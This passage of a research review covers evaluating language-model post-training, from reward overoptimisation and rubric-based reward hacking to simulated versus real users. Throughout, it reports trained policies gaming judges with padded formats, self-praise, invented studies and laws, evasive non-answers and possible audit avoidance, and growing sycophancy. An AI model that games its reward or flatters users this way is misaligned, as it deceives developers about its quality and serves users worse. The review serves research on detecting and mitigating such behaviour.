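A developer can respond by collecting more comparisons, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gold scores of possible responses have a standard deviation of σ. If the proxy learned from M comparisons and the policy's KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in gold score cannot exceed

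$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ and a million allow up to 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 38 percent. A curve of this general shape fitted the experiments closely. It also suggests how far to let a policy drift, since K should grow roughly in line with log M, and any further movement risks overoptimisation.

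Collecting new human comparisons of the latest policies' answers can help more. Bai and colleagues did this and retrained the reward model on those comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained on an equally large set of older comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead retrains the reward model with reweighted data as the policy changes. This method reached higher gold scores than adjusting the drift penalty could.

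### A rubric score that climbs while the gold score falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* that the same pattern appears with rubrics, even though explicit criteria seem harder to exploit than a single learned number. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 other medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. They didn't use the gold judge for the reward because it cost 20 times as much per word.

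They tracked four quantities:

- **Gold score:** the stronger judge's score on the test prompts.
- **Proxy–gold gap:** how much higher the training judge scored the same responses.
- **Overclaim fraction:** the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the gold judge failed.
- **Training reward:** the score on the full training rubrics, which shows whether a remedy has merely slowed learning.

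Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this. A constant error cancels out when you compare two training steps, just as it does when you compare two methods, so a falling gold score would mean falling quality.

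The argument is correct, but it holds only for a bias of a constant number of points. A judge with fixed preferences can still produce an error that changes as the answers change. Suppose the gold judge deducts 5 points from any answer with headings, and the share of such answers grows from 20 to 80 percent. The gold score then falls by 3 points even if quality stays the same, and 3 points is about the size of the late decline in the medical run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a bias that changes with the policy, so they also examined the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. Few readers would want such answers, so at least the large fall on science questions probably reflects a real loss of quality.

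### Hiding part of the rubric

The remedy, *rubric dropout*, removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each step. A tidy bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, but it gets credit for that only when the criterion is in use. The same remaining criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

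Randomly removing criteria might help because it makes the reward for a one-criterion trick less reliable than the reward for a broadly better answer. Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 4 weighted points, one through a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

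| Qwen3-8B, average over steps 400–600 | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, full rubric | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

The late gold score was higher with dropout than without it in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, and equal in the other. The training reward barely changed. The consistency is encouraging, but most settings had only one training run. Yang and colleagues ran the same dropout method twice in only one setting, and those two runs differed by 3.1 points, more than the gain in the medical rows of the table. The gain on science is harder to attribute to chance.

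Dropout mainly slows the decline. The medical gold score peaked at 31.5 percent with dropout and 31.2 percent without, so a developer who checked the gold score regularly and stopped at the peak would have done about as well without it. Even with dropout, the science gold score fell 16.4 points after its peak.

Repeated criteria weaken the method, because when two criteria require the same thing, independent dropout at 50 percent removes both only a quarter of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to half, and it improved the gold score further in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. One of those results, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, would have reversed if they had used the earlier pair of runs.

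### Errors in applying a rubric and errors in the rubric

A policy can exploit a judge that misapplies the criteria, or it can satisfy the criteria and still write a worse answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these problems. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

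Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40 percent. Because it counts only new credits, the rate reflects what the policy is currently learning and excludes mistakes that were present from the start.

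With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts. By the end, most of the apparent progress was not recognised by any panel member. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical prompts and between 19 and 28 percent on science prompts, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

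The researchers then asked the panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model, this time without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

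A better judge therefore fixed much of the first problem but not the second. This fits the lopsided rubric weights described earlier. During training, the policy met many more of the criteria about what an answer should contain, but slightly fewer of those about errors and unwanted content. The researchers found these patterns together but did not change the rubrics to test whether one caused the other.

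They also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers with the rubric hidden. As the policy absorbs the rubric, the probabilities with and without it converge. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in every run, while the weak judge's score gave no reason to stop. It is an easily computed diagnostic measure of when training stops helping by the panel's standard, and it inherits any mistakes in that standard.

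### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

An LLM judge supplies the clean score, and b is 1 if the response has a planted feature and 0 otherwise. The planted features are particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. Because b is either 0 or 1, the average difference between the two scores is exactly half the share of responses with the feature. If the difference rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the share has grown from 10 to 80 percent.

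The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. On HealthBench, exploitation began at step 68 for blessing phrases, 91 for favoured words and 460 for self-praise. The policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear early in training in answers that were good anyway. Ordinary learning then reinforces the feature along with the good answers, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. The policy exploited the biases in the same order on the other dataset, although six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

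The planted bonus also lowered scores on HealthBench. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. With the self-praise bonus, it ended at 36.1. With the bonus for favoured words, it reached 44.4, so a developer who compared only the scores before and after training would have seen an improvement and missed that the score was 3 points lower than with the clean reward.

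CHERRL provides ground truth about when and how much the policy exploits the planted bias, but not about quality, because the clean score still comes from an LLM judge with biases of its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore call it an operational reference. CHERRL is best used to test detection methods. An LLM agent that saw only the rubrics, prompts, responses and biased scores estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average.

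### Occasional gold checks

If a gold judge is too expensive to score every response, a developer can use it to check a random sample and penalize responses that the proxy overrated. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such audits with small models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They measured proxy and gold scores in standard deviations to put them on a common scale. Without audits, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, depending on the models used.

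The policies' behavior depended on the reward model. Policies trained against a Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 percent of test questions. Those trained against a Llama reward model became evasive and left 67 or 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy's model family. The two reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown which problem each would cause.

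In the audit experiments, each response had a probability p of an audit. An unaudited response received its proxy score z<sub>p</sub>. An audited one received its gold score z<sub>g</sub>, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a tolerance τ:

$$R = z_g - F\max(0,\ z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

The researchers kept the audit rate times the fine multiplier (p × F) at 1, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Suppose a response has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.8, so the proxy overrates it by 0.7 more than the tolerance of 0.5. If 20 percent of responses are audited and F = 5, the response gets a reward of −2.7 when audited. If 2 percent are audited and F = 50, it gets −34.2, and a few such responses can dominate an update.

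Because the gold score now entered training, it was no longer a neutral measure of the result. Judges from a different model family, Gemma 4, therefore compared the final policies with the starting model:

| Training condition | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2%, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 5%, no fines | 68.0% |
| Random audits of 20%, small fines | 71.4% |
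| Targeted audits | 73.1% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The targeted audits checked a response when the training reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. They were meant to cover 5 percent of responses but covered 8.2 percent as the policy changed. They also created a threshold that the policy could avoid audits by staying below. Slightly more responses than expected fell just under it, but the evidence that the policy learned to avoid audits is weak because the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

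The row for 2 percent audits shows why the separate judge was necessary. These audits cut the share of the proxy gain that lacked a matching gold gain from 41 to 20 percent, but the improvement measured by the Gemma judges was only 0.6 percentage points. The gold score had become partly circular too, because it was used in training.

Two common alternatives did worse than no audits. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4 percent, and rewarding the lower score of two reward models from different families lowered it to 61.4 percent. The best audits added only 6.5 points, so audits reduce overoptimisation but are no substitute for a better reward model.

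### When the gold judge is also a model

Apart from the human comparisons by Stiennon and Bai and their colleagues, the gold scores in these experiments came from models. Like the related metric in the best-of-16 example, such a score includes any error it shares with the proxy, so the gap between the two scores does not show that error. Suppose that during training the benefit to users rises by 0.2, the shared error by 0.5 and the proxy's own error by 0.3, while the gold judge's own error stays the same. The proxy score then rises by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.7. The gap of 0.3 looks modest, and most of the progress seems real, but the benefit to users makes up less than a third of the rise in the gold score.

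CHERRL contains a possible example. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 and the one trained on the clean reward scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares whole answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. This difference is small, but the researchers suspect that the LLM judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

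The same caution applies to unfavorable results. The panel preferred the original medical model once the rubric was removed, which is good evidence that the rubric missed something. It is weaker evidence that patients would prefer the original, because they may value completeness more than the panel's models do. The panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that agreement was about whether a response meets a criterion, not which response a patient would choose.

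LLM judges and people can agree about whether training improved a model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four LLM judges and a group of human annotators compare a trained policy with its starting model without knowing which was which. The majority of the judges chose the trained policy in 63.3 percent of comparisons and the starting model in 13.3 percent. The majority of the annotators chose the trained policy in 50.7 percent and the starting model in 8.7 percent, with far more ties. Excluding ties, both groups favoured the trained policy more than 80 percent of the time. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, so it can't show whether the answers were correct. It does show that people also saw an improvement, which another LLM judge could not have shown.

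## What real users show that simulated users and matched scores miss

Developers of personalised systems rarely test them on their intended users. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, searched the proceedings of ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, for papers with "personalization" or "personalized" in the title. Of the 31 that presented a new method or evaluation, only two included a study with real end users, one with eight people and the other with 1,233. More than half used LLM judges, and only ten checked whether the judge was reliable. A title search will miss some papers, but probably not enough to change the finding that user studies are rare. The few studies that tested the same system with and without real users are therefore important evidence.

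### A research assistant that did well on synthetic users

Balepur and colleagues' system, MyScholarQA, writes reports that answer scientific questions. It first reads papers a researcher has picked and infers a profile, a list of statements about what the researcher knows, believes and prefers. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, which the researcher can edit or reject. It then writes a report that follows the approved actions.

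The first evaluation used synthetic users instead of real ones. Each synthetic user was a set of papers by one computer scientist. The developers paired each set with a question from an existing benchmark, which gave 291 test cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the judging. It rated 97.1 percent of the statements in the profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. The reports scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures. When the judge was given a profile, it chose the personalised actions over generic ones 91 to 95 percent of the time.

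That last figure is a matching score, because the judge compared the actions with the profile that had produced them. In a pilot with an earlier version, five researchers liked the personalised and generic actions about equally, at roughly 60 percent each. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but unlike the judge, they were rating whether they wanted the actions.

The developers then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. The participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, and thought aloud as they used the system. They were satisfied with 73 percent of the profile statements, actions and results they judged. The table lists the nine most common complaints about the rest.

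| Part of the system | Complaint | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Treats something true of some papers as true of the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a contrast that misdescribes the user | 12.2% |
| Action | Is too narrow | 43.8% |
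| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% |

One of the offline metrics did check whether reports followed the actions, so Balepur and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say their metrics could detect none of these errors. But that metric gave credit if a report followed an action at any point, while the participants also noticed what was missing. Some rarer complaints would be hard to detect from the text. For example, a statement could be true of a researcher's papers but unimportant to the researcher, or the researcher might not trust the system to carry out an action.

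The developers tested whether LLM judges could find these errors when told what to look for. They matched each output that a participant disliked with two that the same participant liked, and asked four LLM judges to predict the verdicts. The judges saw the same context as the participant, plus a definition of the error and six solved examples. Always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge beat that baseline for any of the nine errors. Using fewer examples or leaving out the definition didn't help.

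The judges may still have had some skill despite this result. Some errors had little more than 50 test cases, and with 54 cases a judge would need about 80 percent accuracy to beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. A better prompt or training on real users' verdicts might also improve the judges. But a developer relying on these judges would have learned very little about what the participants disliked.

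The interviews were good for finding errors, but they had no comparison group, so the 73 percent satisfaction rate doesn't show that personalisation helped. The only evidence that it did comes from the pilot, in which all five researchers preferred the personalised reports to those from the underlying generic system.

### Testing a model on the people it learned from

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a much larger comparison. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot responses and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, without knowing which was which:

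- **Generic:** the model as Meta released it.
- **Pooled:** the 8-billion-parameter model after further training on everybody's ratings.
- **Individual:** the same model and ratings, plus a short learned code for each participant that tells the model whose preferences to follow.
- **Prompted:** a generic model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that receives a written description of the participant in its instructions.

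Each participant held conversations on four topics. They typed an opening message, chose the best of the four replies, talked to all four versions for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Version | Chosen first | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
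| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's ratings improved the model's ratings, but three-quarters of the gain came from the pooled data. Tailoring the model to the individual added only 1.5 points. In the choice of first reply, the tailored model's advantage over the pooled one narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. Similarly, the population average accounted for more than half of CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personal, because people who return to the same topics get answers shaped by their own earlier ratings.

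The prompted version did worse than the generic one. This is a problem for benchmarks like PrefDisco, which treat a model that has read the user's profile as the best achievable result. Ninety-two percent of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences, so outdated descriptions don't explain the result. A more likely cause is that the prompted version wrote shorter first replies, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the generic one. After an adjustment for length, its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The models were also small and the researchers had not optimised the prompts, so a stronger model might make better use of the same description. But a score that checked only whether replies fitted the description could easily have missed that people liked them less.

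### What the preferred versions did differently

The two trained versions wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer on average than those of the other two, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length shrank both trained versions' leads over the generic model, and the pooled version's lead shrank more. The individual version still had a significant lead on every measure.

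Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the replies for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. The table shows how much training raised each trait and, for replies of the same length, how many rating points were associated with one extra point of the trait. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the higher ratings.

| Trait | Increase from training | Rating points per point of trait | Product |
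|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. If these associations are causal, specific advice contributed slightly more to the measured gain than flattery and friendliness combined. This is fairly encouraging, although it depends on an LLM's scores for the traits. But part of the gain would then have come from behaviour that may not serve people well over months of use, which an experiment lasting less than an hour couldn't test.

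### The same experiment with simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The model received the person's demographics, values and description of how AI should behave. In one condition, it ranked the four conversations the real participant had held. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same topics and ranked those.

To measure agreement about individuals, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four versions make six pairs. If a simulated participant orders C pairs in the same way as the real one and D pairs the opposite way, then

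$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Without ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. For comparison, the researchers also checked how well each person's ranking agreed with their own ratings from the same session.

| Comparison with the participant's ranking | Correlation across all participants | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
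|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judging the participant's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o judging its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The overall results look almost perfect, while the individual results are not far above chance (50 percent for pairs and 25 percent for the favourite). However, a high correlation is easier to reach with only four versions, two of which people clearly preferred. Despite the 0.99 correlation, GPT-4o ranked the pooled version above the individual one when it judged the real conversations. The 0.57 figure, by contrast, is a demanding standard, because people tend to agree with opinions they expressed a few minutes earlier.

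Some of the disagreement between GPT-4o and individual participants comes from GPT-4o's bias toward the version listed first, rather than from the participants' tastes. When GPT-4o judged its own conversations, it ranked the first version best 44.9 percent of the time and the last version best only 7.2 percent of the time. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancels in the overall ranking, but it still distorts individual verdicts. Averaging GPT-4o's verdicts over several orders would probably have improved its agreement with individuals.

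The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy debates, such as the merits of a universal basic income, rather than subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and immigration. It flattered the assistant far more than people did. In real conversations, a user's flattery tended to make the assistant more flattering in its next reply, but in simulated ones it had the opposite effect. A developer who used only simulated conversations to test for growing sycophancy could therefore miss it.

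### Why errors about individuals matter most for personalisation

A simulation that gets average preferences right is enough to decide which of several generic assistants people prefer overall. But a personalised method has to give each person the right answer for them, so a simulation that attributes one person's preferences to another can reverse the result.

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients want plain words and 40 want full technical detail. A simulator knows this split but not who belongs to which group, so it gives each simulated patient a preference at random in the same proportions. On average, it will match the real preference of

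$$60 \times 0.6 + 40 \times 0.4 = 52$$

patients. Now compare three ways of writing the answers:

| Method | Simulated patients who get what they want | Real patients who get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words for everyone | 60 | 60 |
| Tailored to the real patients | 52 | 100 |
| Tailored to the simulated patients | 100 | 52 |

The simulation gives the generic method exactly the right score. But it ranks the perfectly personalised method last, and gives a perfect score to a method that serves real patients worse than using plain words for everyone. The third row shows what can happen when a method learns from the same invented profiles that its simulated users follow.

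Real simulators match people's judgments better than this one does, as GPT-4o's above-chance agreement shows. But the individual version's advantage over the pooled one was small, and a simulated test with errors this large is a poor way to detect it.

### Customers who are too easy to help

Simulated users can also distort results by making an assistant's job easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people and 31 LLM simulators play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

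The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, perhaps partly because the simulators were more forthcoming. In one task, a person returning an air purifier at first gave only a name and postcode, had to add details when the agent couldn't verify them, wasn't sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o explained the same request in full sentences and finished in three. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's. PrefDisco's simulated users avoid this particular fault because they are instructed to volunteer nothing.

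Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification, and reactions to mistakes. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored lower, between 46.9 and 67.2.

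Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't fix the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but overdid the doubt and showed even less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The models also generally rated the service higher than people did. GPT-5.1 scored the same conversations above the human customers' ratings by 18 percent of the scale for overall performance and 55 percent for how human the agent seemed, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

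The benchmark's automatic check of the final database didn't match people's judgments well either. Customers considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of conversations that failed the check. The researchers treat this as a weakness of the check, and others have found faults in the benchmark. But customers can't see the database and may leave happy even if the agent booked the wrong flight. For a question of fact like this, a correct automatic check would be better evidence than the customer's opinion.

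The human data has limits too. The participants were role-playing from instructions and had no real flight to change. GPT-5 screened out those who seemed careless, and in a check of 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the people who wrote least like a language model, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

The main comparison also used only one agent, so it shows that simulators can inflate a success rate, but not that they rank agents wrongly. They could rank agents wrongly if one agent is better at drawing out missing information, because a simulated customer who volunteers everything removes that agent's advantage.

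### Predicting the result of an A/B test

In an *A/B test*, a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of real users and compares what they do. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports that *SimAB*, an earlier system of simulated users, could predict which version would win. Companies often also need to know how much a change will improve their product, which seems harder to predict.

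Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *USERARENA*, compared eight simulators with a large shopping platform's A/B test of two ways to rank products. Each simulator simulated the same 10,000 users, showing half of them each ranking. The researchers divided the simulated change in click-through rate by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

All eight simulators got the direction right, but the sizes varied widely. Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.004. Five simulators with specialised training scored between 0.020 and 0.713, with the researchers' own scoring highest. Two large general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overshot, scoring 1.576 and 2.154. If the new ranking really raised the click-through rate by 2 percentage points and the company needed at least 1 point to justify the change, four of the five specialised simulators would lead it to reject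 a worthwhile change.

A simulator can imitate individual steps better than another and still predict the effect less accurately. Customer-R1 predicted shoppers' next actions more accurately than STA (31.1 versus 29.0 percent) but reproduced less of the real effect (19 versus 30 percent). The eight correct answers about the effect's direction are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because Zhao and colleagues tested only one pair of rankings, and a random guess would have a 50 percent chance of picking the right one.

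*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines on its readers, and found that raw LLM outputs recovered only 39 percent of the effect on people. Calibrating the outputs against human results closed the gap. Simulated responses can therefore contain useful information even when the effect size is wrong, but correcting it requires human data.

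### How far comparisons cancel the errors

The best argument for simulated users is that many of their errors should affect both sides of a comparison and cancel out. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much these errors cancel out in opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys.

All six models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, so agreement among simulators is weak evidence that they are right. About two-thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. But the average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points, because the errors that vary between countries don't cancel and a comparison includes those from both.

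Correcting the predictions with real answers helped more. Zerhoudi used answers from seven countries to estimate the average error for each answer option, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five countries. This reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 points. A developer who compares two methods on the same simulated users could likewise be left with errors larger than the difference between the methods, although surveys differ from conversations with an assistant.

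Disagreement among simulators can still show where human checks are most urgent, because it predicted well which comparisons between countries were wrong. Even so, among the 80 percent of comparisons with the least disagreement, more than half of those that Zerhoudi could classify were off by over 10 points.

*SimulatorArena* makes a stronger case for simulation. Evaluation with its profile-based simulators had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.70 for writing and slightly higher for mathematics tutoring, at less than 3 percent of the cost of human evaluation. That is good value for a developer who wants to discard the weakest of 20 prototypes. However, each correlation is based on 27 averages, one for each combination of nine assistants and three difficulty levels (for tutoring) or document types (for writing). The profiles also came from the real conversations that the simulators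 were imitating, which a developer testing a new assistant wouldn't have.

The averages also hide large differences between people. SimulatorArena includes 186 pairs of people who worked on the same writing topic with the same assistant. In 41.9 percent of the pairs, the two ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. A simulator could predict the average rating well and still fail to predict which of the two people would be satisfied.

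Simulated users are therefore most useful for finding obvious faults and for separating systems that differ widely. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A personalised method also needs to be tested with the people whose preferences it learned, so Kirk and colleagues went back to the participants from two years earlier.

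## Asking users for an overall judgement, and what it can miss

A test with the right people can still be unfair if the wording of its questions leads them to judge answers by the criteria in the method's preference model. If patients rate an answer's jargon and empathy before giving an overall verdict, many will probably base the verdict on those two qualities.

### Asking without steering the answer

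A form that avoids this could work as follows:

1. **The task.** Each user brings a question of their own and goes through the whole conversation, since a method that asks five questions before it answers also costs the user effort.
2. **The systems.** The user sees them under neutral labels and in random order.
3. **The overall question.** The form first asks something like "Which of these would you rather have had, for what you were trying to do?" It doesn't list any qualities to consider.
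4. **The options.** The user can pick either system, call them equally good, or say that neither was good enough.
5. **The reason.** The user explains the choice in their own words.
6. **The details.** Only then does the form ask about particular attributes, and the user can no longer change the overall answer.

Users should judge their own tasks because outsiders have to guess what somebody else needed. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) checked two LLM judges against human annotators. Two annotators compared each pair of dialogues and said which one the user would find more satisfying, or that they were about the same. The two annotators gave the same answer only 47.4 percent of the time. The judges agreed with people in 59.0 percent of ratings, but this doesn't show that the judges' criteria, such as tone and clarity, were the right ones, because the annotators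 were given the same criteria.

The annotators chose "about the same" in 22 percent of ratings, while the two LLM judges called a tie in 0.6 and 7.4 percent of pairs. Forcing the annotators to pick one would have turned many of their ties into nearly random choices.

An answer of "neither was good enough" gives different information from a tie. Suppose 40 of 100 users choose system A, 25 choose system B and 35 reject both. A wins 62 percent of the comparisons in which users chose a system, but that figure leaves out the 35 users who found neither good enough.

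The written reasons can reveal attributes missing from the developer's list. For example, patients may keep writing that they wanted to know whether to go to hospital, which ratings of jargon could not have shown. The reasons are less reliable for explaining why people chose an answer, because they may not notice that its length or friendliness swayed them.

### A "holistic" ranking with four named aspects

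In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed some of these steps but gave annotators a list of aspects to consider. Their model answers long Chinese posts from people seeking psychological support. Before replying, it works through four layers: the person's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from the reply, and a strategy for responding.

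Twenty members of the public ranked the replies of six models to a sample of 100 posts. The replies were anonymous and in random order. Yao and colleagues call the ranking a holistic judgement, but they told annotators to base it on four aspects, and three of these resemble parts of the method:

| Aspect given to annotators | Closest part of the method |
|---|---|
| Fluency, with a penalty for wordiness | None |
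| Identifying the person's dilemma and emotions | The first two layers; a reward model trained to reject replies with mismatched emotions |
| Comforting in a genuine, non-formulaic way | The fourth layer, which draws on active listening; a reward model trained to reject generic sentences |
| Practical suggestions | The third and fourth layers, which decide whether the person wants advice and plan the reply |

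The overlap is a weakness, but a milder one than grading with the method's own reward model. Most people would want these qualities in a supportive reply, and the annotators applied the same aspects to every model and could weigh them as they liked. But the list may have drawn attention to what the method does well and away from what it omits, such as whether a reply should urge someone to get professional help. Yao and colleagues could have tested this by giving half the annotators no list. The annotators also hadn't written the posts, so they were judging how comforting a reply would be for somebody else.

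Annotators ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3 percent of the time on posts from the same collection as the training data, against 16.3 percent for the runner-up. On posts from an older collection, its lead was smaller, at 37.5 to 28.0 percent. Its share was 2.7 times the runner-up's on the first set of posts and 1.3 times on the older set. Yao and colleagues incorrectly give the first ratio as nearly four.

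The ranking also shows how Empathy-R1 placed when it did not come first, which the win rate leaves out. On the first collection, annotators ranked it second only 12 percent of the time and third or lower 44 percent of the time, so they preferred at least two other replies to it about as often as they ranked it first. Their written reasons could have helped a developer understand why.

### Choices, ratings, prices and return visits

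Yao and colleagues used rankings because earlier research had found them more consistent than absolute scores. Rankings also have drawbacks, and other measures can fill some of the gaps:

| Measure | What it adds | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice or ranking | Is unaffected by how generous or strict a user is | Gives no size for the difference, and the winner may still be poor |
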